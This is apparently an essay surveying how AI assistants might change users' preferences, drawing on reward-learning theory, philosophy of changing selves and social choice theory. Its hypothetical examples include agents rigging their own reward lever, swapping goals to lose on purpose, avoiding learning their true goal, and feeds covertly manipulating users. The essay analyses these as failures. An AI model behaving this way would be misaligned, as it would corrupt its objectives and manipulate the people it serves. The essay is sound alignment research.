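Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true. *Reward function learning* (Armstrong, 2018) illustrates the difference with a household robot that doesn't yet know whether its job is cooking or washing.

| How the robot learns its job | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable | What the robot does |
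|---|---|---|---|
| from a lever that it can set itself | no | no | cooks, then sets the lever to "cooking" |
| from its owner | yes | yes | asks the owner, then does that job |
| from an adult or an infant, whichever it asks first | yes | no | asks the infant, who is nearer |
| from the adult only | yes | yes | asks the adult, then does that job |

The robot with the lever behaves worst. Cooking the pizzas is worth 1 if its job is cooking and 0 if its job is washing, and each turn subtracts 0.05. If it cooked and switched itself off, it would get 0.95 or −0.05, depending on the job. Instead it takes three more turns to go to the lever and gets 0.8 or −0.2, which is worse for either job. It does so because its goal counts as half cooking and half washing until it sets the lever, and by that standard the quicker plan is worth only 0.45.

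The robot that can ask an infant instead of an adult has a subtler fault, which is that it can choose whom to obey and picks the infant to save a few steps. The infant answers at random, and the robot has no idea what the adult will say, so it expects a 50 per cent chance of "cooking" from either. The process is unriggable because the robot can't change that expectation by choosing whom to ask. According to *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, however, this kind of process generally stops being unriggable if the agent gains extra information. If the robot knew what the infant was going to say, for example, it could pick its job by deciding whom to ask.

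Armstrong and colleagues give a starker example of an unriggable process that an agent can still exploit. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap its goal for the opposite one. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process remains unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

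They also show that an agent may avoid learning what its goal should be. In a small simulation, an agent can collect money, worth 10 if it should be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it should be a doctor. It learns which goal is correct by asking a parent, and in one version it already knows that both parents will say "doctor". Until it asks, its goal is an equal mix of the two, so it goes straight for the money. This scores 4.9 under the mixed goal but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it, when it could have scored 0.9. An assistant that knew Alice still wanted help with her diet might have a similar reason not to ask her.

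Any learning process can be changed so that the agent can't influence the goal it learns, by defining that goal with a hypothetical question. Suppose an agent must pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now. It can choose its own goal by writing one and putting it in the envelope. If it must instead pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, writing a new one doesn't change what it must pursue.

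For Bob, the corresponding goal is whatever he would have wanted if nobody had switched on the system. This is the natural shifts reward again, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. An uninfluenceable process prevents the assistant's actions from changing its goal, but not from changing the person. *Reward function learning* points out that a goal that never changes is also uninfluenceable. An assistant could therefore meet the condition by serving Bob's first self forever. A robot that asks the adult what to do and then does the opposite would also meet it.

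The same post acknowledges that almost any process that uses human feedback is riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. Armstrong explains why in the comments on *Reward function learning*. When an AI asks people about their preferences, it learns about them, they learn about themselves, and they also form new preferences. He thinks forming new preferences is unavoidable because people's existing ones are so incomplete, and he sees no clear line between manipulating people and helping them work out what they want.

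A commenter replied that an AI could ask questions without predicting how they would change the answers, and so would have no reason to ask leading ones. This is a good reply to the worry about deliberate manipulation. But a question can lead someone unintentionally, so the proposal also depends on unintended influence being harmless.

### What would it mean to do nothing?

The natural shifts reward and the ban on influence both compare the assistant with inaction. The meaning of inaction is obvious in Bob's example, but a news feed has to show something. An empty page, the newest posts, the most popular posts and a random selection could each count as doing nothing.

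Suppose Lena follows a hundred accounts, and the busiest ones post about politics. If her feed showed every post in order, half of it would be political. If it chose topics at random, a tenth would be political, and an empty page would have no politics. A feed that is 30 per cent political shows her less politics than the full feed but three times as much as the random one. Whether it draws her into politics or away from it depends on which of these three baselines the designer compares it with.

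Researchers have defined an assistant's inaction differently. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect a feed ranked by users' votes to show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues use random recommendations in one version of their method, but in their simulation these also change what users like.

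With a daily assistant, it is hard to choose when the inaction used as a baseline should begin. Suppose an assistant has organised someone's work and kept her company for five years. If it does nothing from today, the sudden loss may change her more than another year of its help would. A baseline that starts today also includes the effects of everything the assistant has already done to her. In the example, Bob returns to his natural self as soon as the system stops, but a real convert may keep his new beliefs for years, and a rule that starts from today would count those beliefs as his natural ones.

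Another possible baseline is what she would be like if she had never had the assistant. Nobody can observe that life, and in it she might have used a competitor's assistant. Farquhar and colleagues note that their path-specific effects generally can't be measured by experiment beyond a single time step, so they calculate them in simulations. A simulation of five years of someone's life would be largely guesswork. Carroll and colleagues still find the baseline useful for theory, and suggest that developers be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define.

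Even a perfect baseline wouldn't suit an assistant meant to change people. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, for which beneficial influence may be the main reason to build them.

Suppose Omar is afraid of flying and asks an assistant for help. It could guide him through six unpleasant practice sessions and then book him on ten flights to see his family. While he is afraid, he rates each session at −5, each flight at −10 and staying at home at 0. After the sessions, he would rate each flight at +5.

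Omar would still be afraid without the assistant, so under natural shifts reward the plan scores −30 − 100 = −130 and he stays at home. A ban on influence rules out the sessions because they are meant to change him. Real-time reward supports the plan, with a total of −30 + 50 = 20, but it also supports turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. None of these rules depends on whether the person asked for the change, as Omar did and Bob did not.

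## Can a person's past, present and future selves be combined into one verdict?

Omar's fearful self would rather stay at home, but his later self would be glad to have flown. An assistant could look for a verdict that takes both selves into account instead of letting one of them decide. Philosophers and economists were looking for such a verdict long before AI assistants existed. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always does what best reconciles and satisfies their past, present and future desires.

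### Do past and future aims give reasons now?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers a man who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, but no longer does. We want many things only on the condition that we still want them when the time comes. Someone who looks forward to an afternoon swim, for example, wants to swim only if they still feel like it by then. But the young man wanted to write poetry even if he later changed his mind. Yet few people think he must now write poems for the sake of his younger self.

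Parfit used this case against the theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself over a whole life, with every time counting equally. If a desire stops counting once it is past, then different times don't count equally, and a defender of the theory has to explain why a desire that someone doesn't yet have should count in full today.

Another of Parfit's cases supports giving priority to the earlier self's wishes. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates, and he plans to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. When he asks years later, she is in the same position as Alice's assistant, and many people feel that she should keep her promise. Parfit's view that commitments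 bind less as psychological connections weaken makes the strength of her obligation a matter of degree, but it doesn't provide a formula for calculating it.

Economists treated the problem as a question about welfare. Suppose a town replaces its opera house with a football stadium, and ten years later the residents love football and never think about opera. They are worse off by their old tastes but better off by their new ones. Carroll and colleagues credit John Harsanyi with the first thorough treatment by an economist, in 1953. Harsanyi wanted to judge welfare by people's own preferences instead of an outside standard, so he had to assume that one can compare how satisfied a person is before and after their tastes change. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker took a similar approach in 1971. Jon Elster later objected that this approach left open whose point of view should count and when it is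 paternalistic to choose for someone.

### A weighted average of selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) treats a person as a group of selves. Each self assigns a number, called a utility, to a whole possible life, and the present self chooses on behalf of them all, using a weighted average of these numbers.

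In one of his examples, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now rates a life in the police at 3 and a life in conservation at 5, because she likes to make her own decisions. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate that life at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change. Suppose her present self has weight α, her future self has weight 1 − α, and her past selves have no weight. Joining the police then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7. Even if she gives her present self twice as much weight as her future self, joining the police scores higher, at 5.33.

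The same method can be tried on Bob over ten steps. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout is worth −1000 to natural Bob and +1000 to influenced Bob. Doing nothing is worth +100 and −1000. If influenced Bob has weight w and natural Bob has the rest, the averages are

- conspiracy theories throughout: −1000(1 − w) + 1000w = 2000w − 1000;
- doing nothing: 100(1 − w) − 1000w = 100 − 1100w.

Converting Bob is therefore better if w is above 1100/3100, or about 0.355. With equal weights, the system converts him.

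This calculation counts both Bobs' judgments of both courses of events. Pettigrew includes only the selves who exist in a given life, so Aneri's police self has no say about the life in which she never joins. Under this rule, influenced Bob has no say about a life in which the system leaves him alone. Doing nothing then scores 100 whatever the weights, and converting him is better only if w is above 0.55. Doing nothing is now better if the two Bobs get equal weight, but converting him is better if each of the ten steps gets equal weight, because influenced Bob is present at nine of them.

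The present self sets the weights, but in Pettigrew's view it owes every other self some weight, unless it finds that self's values morally abhorrent. It may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices it benefits from, or to a future self whom the decision will affect most. Beyond these obligations, it is free to favour the selves in whom it recognises itself.

Natural Bob may well find conspiracy theorists abhorrent and give influenced Bob no weight, and influenced Bob may feel the same about natural Bob. Even if each gives himself only three quarters of the weight and lets both selves judge both options, natural Bob will choose to be left alone and influenced Bob will choose more conspiracy theories. An assistant that used the current Bob's weights at every step would behave just like one that replans for the current self.

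Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, accepts that the weights change over time, but argues that someone who chooses for a group must give the others some weight without having to ask what weights the others would have set in the same position. This is a fair answer for a person making their own decision. It is less help to an assistant, because the assistant isn't one of Bob's selves and has no weights of its own to use.

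Carroll and colleagues also note that Natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the wishes of a happy conspiracy theorist, in which case weighting the two Bobs afterwards would count that opinion twice.

### Putting the selves on one scale

The weights also depend on what the ratings mean. The table shows how much weight influenced Bob needs for the system to convert Bob, as influenced Bob's ratings vary and natural Bob's stay the same.

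| Influenced Bob's ratings | If both selves judge both courses | If only the selves who exist judge |
|---|---|---|
| as before | 0.355 | 0.55 |
| ten times as large | 0.052 | 0.10 |
| 100 points higher at every step | 0.355 | 0.367 |

None of these changes alters what influenced Bob prefers. The usual way to measure the strength of a preference is with gambles, a method due to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone is indifferent between a quiet evening and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of their best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of their worst, then the quiet evening lies 70 per cent of the way from worst to best. The numbers assigned to the worst and best outcomes are arbitrary, like the numbers that Celsius and Fahrenheit assign to the freezing and boiling points of water. A weight of 0.2 for influenced Bob therefore means nothing until someone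 has put both Bobs' preferences on the same scale.

The last row of the table shows why the selves' scores can need a common zero as well as a common unit. Adding 100 points per step makes no difference when both selves judge both courses, because it raises both totals equally, but when influenced Bob exists in only one of the two lives, it raises only that life's total. Pettigrew proves more generally that a common zero is needed if the choice affects which selves will exist.

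Pettigrew considers several ways to set the scale. Harsanyi proposed one for comparing different people, in which a judge imagines being each of them. The judge might, for example, prefer being Ben with a broken leg to being Camille with no job. To compare their own selves, a person would imagine living with another self's values. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this accurately in the cases that trouble them most, such as parenthood, because the other self is so hard to imagine in those cases.

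Another proposal is the zero-one rule, which assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. For Bob, if both selves judge both courses, the rule sets the threshold at exactly one half. Pettigrew rejects the rule because of people like Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse outcomes. Each new worst outcome becomes his 0, which raises the scores of other outcomes, such as eating lemon ice cream, even though imagining something horrible doesn't make the ice cream any better.

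An alternative is to look for two things that a person values the same before and after the change. Such things are hard to find in this theory because each self evaluates whole lives. Aneri's preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream should survive her police training, but a life with chocolate ice cream also includes some job. Once she is an officer, she values every life in the police more than before and every life in conservation less, regardless of which ice cream it includes.

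Pettigrew's solution, which he calls matching intervals, uses the size of such changes. Suppose that before her training Aneri values police work at 2 with vanilla ice cream and 3 with chocolate, and conservation at 4 with vanilla and 5 with chocolate. Looking back, she judges that police work with chocolate has risen by as much as it used to exceed police work with vanilla, so its new value is 4. She also judges that conservation with vanilla has fallen by as much as conservation with chocolate used to exceed it, so its new value is 3. These two values fix her whole new scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a thermometer's.

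Asking Aneri to make this comparison seems reasonable, because she remembers her earlier values and has no reason to misreport them. Bob's comparison is harder to trust. He would be making it after being influenced, and whatever changed his opinions may also have changed his memory of how strongly he held the old ones.

Bob also has a motive to exaggerate, as his natural and influenced selves both did under real-time reward. If both selves judge both courses and their judgments are weighted equally, converting Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores −450. Natural Bob can prevent his conversion by restating his rating of conspiracy theories as −191 per step, which lowers the score for converting him from 0 to −455. Influenced Bob can then reverse the result by raising his own rating to 102.

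The zero-one rule would stop this contest, because a self who doubles all his numbers still ends up with the same 0 and 1. Matching intervals would not stop it, because that method depends on honest reports. So although Pettigrew rejects the zero-one rule as a measure of value, it may be safer for a system whose users can learn how it works. It would still be only a convention, and would not show how much each Bob cares.

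### Can such a choice be rational at all?

Edna Ullmann-Margalit would have doubted that any average could settle such cases. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. Decision theory likewise works for ordinary choices, such as whether to take an umbrella, but fails for big decisions that change the person who makes them, such as whether to emigrate or have a child. A rational choice rests on the chooser's beliefs and desires, and these decisions replace those desires.

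L. A. Paul reached a related conclusion in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Someone who has never been a parent doesn't know what it would be like for them, so they can't assign it a value. They may still choose parenthood to find out what it is like, but then they are choosing for the sake of discovery rather than comparing two lives whose value they know.

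Pettigrew discusses the reply that uncertainty about one's future values can be treated like any other uncertainty. If four out of five people like Aneri come to enjoy police work, she can use those odds as she would use a weather forecast. Paul objects that choosing this way is inauthentic, because it replaces a person's own view of their future with statistics about strangers. This objection is serious for someone who wants to direct their own life, but it matters less for an assistant, which can only ever know Aneri's future as an observer.

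Carroll and colleagues report that Paul, who reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2022, did not find its theory convincing. They consider it a significant step forward, despite their doubts about the weights. Chang goes further than Pettigrew in opposing the sceptics. In *Transformative Choices*, she argues that choices whose later effects transform a person, as in Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's examples, raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice.

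In his 2006 paper *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Krister Bykvist argues that people should choose by considering each person they could become and how that person would evaluate the life they then had, rather than deciding from the standpoint of a single moment. Another of Pettigrew's examples illustrates this. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would then think the book poor and regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing a book that she would consider good.

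Cheragh will regret either choice, so asking which one she would regret doesn't help. But suppose she would rate her life 4 if she wrote the book and 6 if she didn't, even though in that case she would think that writing it would have made her life an 8. Bykvist's approach compares the 4 with the 6, so Cheragh does better not to write.

This answers the claim that there is nothing to base such a choice on. But it still needs a common scale, because the 4 and the 6 come from selves with different standards. It also assumes that later selves are trustworthy judges. Suppose Bob would rate his life 1000 after seeing ten conspiracy theories, but 100 if the system left him alone. Comparing the two ratings would then favor converting him. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to Bykvist, and it is especially strong when the assistant produces the later self.

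### When every self agrees

One way to avoid comparing the selves is to act only when they agree. This idea has roots in the debate about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists its healthiest dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein judge a nudge by whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards, under ideal conditions in which they have all the evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought.

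Paul and Sunstein found a problem with this test. Someone may approve of a nudge only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew gives the example of a government that nudges someone who is happy without children to adopt. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, even though it seems outrageous for a government to do this.

Pettigrew argues, using a case based on one of Bykvist's, that requiring approval both before and after isn't enough either. The table gives his numbers for two people who might adopt a child. Each would keep their present values if they remained childless.

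| | Before: childless life | Before: life as a parent | After adopting: childless life | After adopting: life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption passes the repaired test. But this person values their life as a parent at only 12, when they could have valued a childless life at 120. Staying childless with a slight regret would surely be better.

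Pettigrew therefore requires the option a nudge promotes to have the higher weighted average under both the weights the person sets before the nudge and those they set after it. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, adoption scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 for the unhappy parent, against 120 for staying childless, so the nudge fails, as it should. For the happy parent, adoption scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. It also wins under the later weights, so the nudge that seemed outrageous is now legitimate. This verdict depends on how highly the later self values parenthood. If that value were 20 instead of 128, adoption would score 11 and the nudge would fail.

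Carroll and colleagues extend the simpler test, agreement before and after, to an assistant's whole policy. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction:

E[Σₜ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | policy] ≥ E[Σₜ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | inaction] for every θ.

Inaction always passes, so they add a second condition. The assistant must choose a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. They call the combined objective ParetoUD. It resembles a rule for fair deals in game theory, under which nobody should end up worse off than if they had walked away.

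Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor undecided. The numbers below are invented, but they have the structure that Carroll and colleagues describe.

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
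| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

No policy is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all three rate both careers above staying stuck, so either career is unambiguously desirable. Each career is also Pareto efficient, because switching to the other makes either the cook or the teacher worse off. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, but it would be a mistake to leave Taylor stuck.

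Like the definition of normative ambiguity, ParetoUD never compares one self's ratings with another's. Taylor's selves therefore gain nothing by scaling up their ratings, and nobody has to decide how much each self counts. These properties make the objective attractive, but it rarely lets an assistant do much.

In Bob's case, it leaves only inaction, because even a small chance of a single conspiracy theory lowers natural Bob's expected total. Natural Bob can veto the theories even though influenced Bob would gain a great deal from each one. Tom's treatment for depression has the same numbers as Bob's conversion, so the veto blocks it too. The veto also keeps Omar at home, as his fearful self prefers.

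ParetoUD also gives a veto to selves who never exist. Suppose the system could tell Bob a joke that natural Bob rates at +20. Influenced Bob thinks jokes are a distraction from the truth and rates it at −150, below his −100 for doing nothing. ParetoUD then rules out the joke, even though the only objector is someone Bob would become if the system showed him conspiracy theories. One could limit vetoes to the selves who will actually exist, but which selves exist depends on the system's policy, so the system could remove an objection by making sure that the objector never appears.

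ParetoUD can also be too permissive. It allows the assistant to make Charlie anxious about dehydration, because he then drinks two units of water instead of one, and every possible Charlie approves of that. Each Charlie's level of worry is built into his ratings of both outcomes, so it cancels out when he compares them, and no Charlie rates the change from calm to anxious.

The unhappy parent's case shows the same gap. Adoption beats childlessness by 128 to 120 for the earlier self and by 12 to 8 for the later one, so ParetoUD supports it. ParetoUD forbids adoption for the happy parent, whose earlier self prefers the childless life by 12 to 8. Pettigrew reaches the opposite verdicts with weighted averages. Someone who refuses to compare one self's numbers with another's can't count the fall from 128 to 12 as a loss, or the rise from 8 to 128 as a gain. Whether that is a fault depends on how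 much one trusts the numbers. The example stipulates them, but an assistant that learns from ratings would have to guess them.

### Selves as voters

Perhaps the selves should vote, using a method that needs only their rankings of the options and no common scale. Economists have studied such methods in detail in social choice theory. In the field's most famous result, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet four modest conditions at once. The conditions are that the method produces a consistent group ranking whatever the voters' rankings are, respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options without regard to a third, and does not let one voter decide everything.

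The same analysis can be applied to each of the earlier objectives. Using only the initial or final reward makes one self a dictator, whose preferences alone decide the verdict. The Borda count, which reward models follow when they learn from comparisons, lets a third option affect how two others are ranked. That is why the option of flattery could affect Mina's choice between blunt and softened criticism.

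Pettigrew replies that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to his averages, because they use the strength of preferences as well as their order. This is correct, but using strength avoids the problem only if one can compare it between voters. Amartya Sen showed that an impossibility like Arrow's still holds if each voter's preferences are measured on a separate scale.

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, work out what follows if the units are comparable. They study a group whose decisions change its members' preferences. The group's reward function ranks the options at each step, and they require four things of this ranking:

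- If every member prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
- The ranking of two options depends only on the members' utilities for those two.
- Swapping which member has which utilities makes no difference.
- Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to any one member's, makes no difference.

They prove that the ranking meets these conditions exactly when it orders the options by the sum of the members' utilities. This extends a classic theorem about fixed preferences. The result determines the ranking within each step, but not how to weigh one step against another. The reward could be the sum or, if no sum is negative, its square root, since both give the same order. Over two steps, sums of 0 and 21 are better than 10 and 10 if the group adds them up (21 against 20), but worse if it adds up their square roots (4.6 against 6.3).

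Parkes and Procaccia (*Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, 2013) also modelled group decisions as an MDP, and held that a group should never choose an option if all its members prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth disagree when the aim is long-run welfare. Suppose two friends can spend each of three evenings on a film, which both value at 6, or an Italian lesson, which both value at 4. After one lesson, they would value further lessons at 10. Three films give a total of 36, while three lessons give 8 + 20 + 20 = 48. The lessons therefore give more long-run welfare, though both friends would rather see a film on the first evening.

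Most people will find that acceptable for Italian. But if Bob is the group's only member, the simplest version of the same criterion is real-time reward with later steps discounted by a factor γ. If there is no final step and γ is above 0.55, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher than leaving him alone, even though natural Bob objects to the first one.

Kulkarni and Neth's groups keep the same members even as their preferences change. But if the voters are Bob's selves, the system's actions determine which selves exist. The fourth condition then becomes unsafe. Adding a constant to influenced Bob's utilities doesn't change how he ranks the options at any one step. But when he exists in only one of the two lives, the constant can determine whether converting Bob is worthwhile, as the table of weights showed.

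The number of selves can also change. An assistant that maximises the sum of their utilities has a reason to bring about as many satisfied selves as possible, while one that maximises the average has a reason to avoid selves who are fairly satisfied but below the average. Pettigrew notes that this problem casts doubt on his requirement that weights add up to 1 when possible lives contain different numbers of selves. Philosophers face the same choice between sum and average when they ask how many people there should be, and they haven't settled it.

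A majority vote avoids these sums, but it doesn't help Bob. Suppose each of the ten steps has one vote, cast by Bob as he is when the step begins. If the system shows him conspiracy theories throughout, natural Bob votes against this at the first step and influenced Bob votes for it at the other nine. If the system does nothing, natural Bob approves at all ten. Each policy therefore wins the vote held under it, conspiracy theories by nine to one and doing nothing by ten to nil.

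## Can good changes of mind be told from bad ones?

The system determined the outcome of the votes among Bob's selves by deciding which Bobs would exist to vote. One remedy is to count only the preferences of selves who came about in an acceptable way. A designer would then judge a preference by how it arose, rather than by how strongly or when someone holds it.

Three changes of mind can serve as test cases. Alice's assistant soothed her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly. Bob's feed showed him thousands of true stories about cover-ups until he became suspicious of everything official. Ines took a music course because she needed the credit, and a good teacher led her to love string quartets. Most people would trust Ines's later opinion of the course more than Bob's later opinion of his feed. A good test should explain why, and offer some guidance on Alice's case,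 without first assuming that loving quartets is better than distrusting officials.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster used the fox to illustrate adaptive preferences. People who can't have something often stop wanting it because the wanting is painful, and they neither choose this change nor notice it. Elster saw this as a problem for any theory that measures welfare by how far people get what they want. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum had a similar worry about people who come to accept poverty or oppression.

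Elster contrasted adaptation with learning. Someone who prefers the country while living there, and the city after moving there, has probably just adapted. If they have tried both and prefer the same one wherever they live, they have probably learned something. By this test, Ines has learned something if she would still long for quartets in a town without concerts.

The test helps less with Alice and Bob, because nobody put healthy food out of Alice's reach and both might keep their new attitudes if their options changed. Elster treated manipulation by other people as a separate problem. But his worry applies to systems that control people's options. If a feed stops offering long articles, readers may lose their taste for them, and their satisfaction with short ones is then poor evidence that the change was good.

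Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adapted preferences are rational and worth acting on. For example, an injured runner may come to love swimming because she can still do it, and it would be odd to tell her that this preference doesn't count. Bruckner judged whether a preference is worth acting on by the person's own appraisal of it. The swimmer passes this test because she is glad to love swimming. But the later Bob is also glad to be suspicious, and the later Alice is glad to have stopped worrying, so they pass too. When the same process has shaped both the preference and the appraisal, the test relies on the changed person's judgement, which was already in doubt.

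### Wanting to want something

In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George asked whether people want the preferences they have. He used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 distinction between first-order preferences, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette, and second-order preferences, such as a wish not to want one. George argued that markets serve first-order preferences well but also create many that people would rather not have.

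By this standard, an assistant should give less weight to a craving the person wishes they didn't have. When Alice first asked for help, she wished she didn't want fast food, which is a reason to honour her request. But the soothing removed that wish too. Natural Bob would hate to become suspicious, but the later Bob is pleased that he did. Ines had no opinion beforehand about whether to love quartets.

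Appealing to second-order preferences can also lead to a regress. Alice might want to want salad, but suspect that this wish comes from diet advertising and want to be rid of it. If second-order preferences can correct first-order ones, third-order preferences can presumably correct second-order ones. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by identifying decisively with one of their desires. That stops the regress, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, because a thorough convert identifies decisively with his new desires in either case.

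AI researchers have taken up the idea and call it meta-preferences, meaning preferences about how one's preferences may change. Kanwal and Tran credit it to a 2022 paper by Matija Franklin, Henry Ashton and two colleagues. Designers would probably have to ask users for their meta-preferences directly. Ashton and Franklin pointed out in another 2022 paper that when a system learns from its users repeatedly, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them or taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

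Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answers into account, and ask afterwards whether they approve of any change. They also warn that a platform may profit from ignoring the answers, and that some meta-preferences may be unethical to respect.

Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the DR-MDP so that people can rate changes of θ as well as steps. Suppose the first self rates both. Omar, who is afraid of flying, rated the practice sessions and flights −130 in total and staying at home 0. If he rates losing his fear at +150, the plan scores 20 and the assistant helps him. Natural Bob would give his conversion a large negative rating, so the system leaves him alone. Unlike the earlier objectives, this one depends on whether the person wants the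 change.

But it is still a version of initial reward, and it can lock people in. Someone who grew up in a cult may rate any loss of faith at −1000, and an assistant that follows this rating will keep them from doubting. If the later self rates the change instead, Bob's conversion gets a high rating. And a rule under which the assistant waits for a request doesn't support teaching Ines anything beyond what she needs for her credit.

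### Growing into a value

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who want to change but can't yet fully say why. A student who takes a music course to learn to love music doesn't yet love it, so she can't act on a full grasp of its value. Callard argues that the student can still act rationally, for a "proleptic reason". This kind of reason combines a motive the student already understands, such as wanting to please her teacher, with an admission that there is more to the music than she can hear so far.

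An aspiring person treats her later self as the better judge and works to become that self. Aspiration differs from ambition, in which someone pursues something whose value they think they already understand, such as money. It also differs from deferring to whatever self happens to come next.

The corresponding test is whether the person worked towards the value, hoping to understand it better. It favours the Alice who asked for help, if she was trying to become someone who cares about her health. The later, contented Alice did no such work. Ines may pass the test by the middle of term, if she starts listening to quartets at home to find out what her teacher hears in them. But she fails it on her first day, when she only wants the credit, and a good teacher often has to change a student before the student aspires to anything.

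Bob could also pass if he had admired people who "see through" official accounts and had studied hard to become one of them. One could reply that nobody can aspire to a false value, but a designer would then need to know which values are false. Callard explains well how a change can be someone's own achievement, but that doesn't settle whether the change was good.

### When is a change of values legitimate?

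In *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann (2023) applies the question to AI alignment by distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes of value. The term "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where an institution's legitimacy depends on how it gets and uses its power. An elected government can be legitimate even if its policies are poor, and a change of values could likewise be legitimate whatever the new values are.

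Ammann's workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, requires that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out a system that keeps everyone as they are. An assistant would therefore be at fault if it hid the music course from Ines to protect her existing tastes.

Ammann's preliminary account of legitimacy relies on self-determination. Ines could question her teacher, skip the listening exercises or drop the course, and she formed her own opinion of each piece. Bob chose to keep reading, but he had no say in which stories the feed selected. Alice didn't know that the assistant was influencing her worries. By this standard, Ines's change is the most legitimate and Alice's the least. That ranking seems right, and it doesn't depend on whether quartets are good.

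The account is less helpful when a person's earlier and later selves have each made a free choice. Alice freely asked the assistant to refuse her future requests. In the version of her story where the assistant has done nothing to change her, she later makes one of those requests just as freely. Respect for self-determination supports both the earlier request and the later one, but the assistant can't grant both. Ammann accepts that self-determination alone doesn't settle which changes are legitimate.

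### The marks of manipulation

Bad changes may be easier to define than good ones. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find four features in existing definitions of manipulation. The table applies them to the three cases.

| Mark | Alice's assistant | Bob's feed | Ines's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive: does the influencer gain from the change? | yes, higher satisfaction | yes, more reading | perhaps, better course reviews |
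| Intent: does the influencer plan for the change? | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Covertness: is the person unaware of the influence? | yes | partly | hardly |
| Harm: does the change leave the person worse off? | probably, in health | natural Bob would say so | no |

The teacher has more obvious intentions than either system, so intent can't be what makes influence bad. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, to avoid deciding which kinds do harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative, even though a student may have asked for that influence. Some attempts to undo what happened to Bob would also count as manipulation. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories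 by 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

Intent is also hard to establish in a machine. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects some objective. One could test this by changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether it adapts. If soothing words stopped working on Alice and the assistant found another way to quiet her worries, that would suggest it intended to quiet them. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, or on how much of it a definition should require.

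Incentives to manipulate are easier to study because they come from training, and removing them makes manipulation less likely. But an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, since an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance and a trained one may never learn to act on its incentive.

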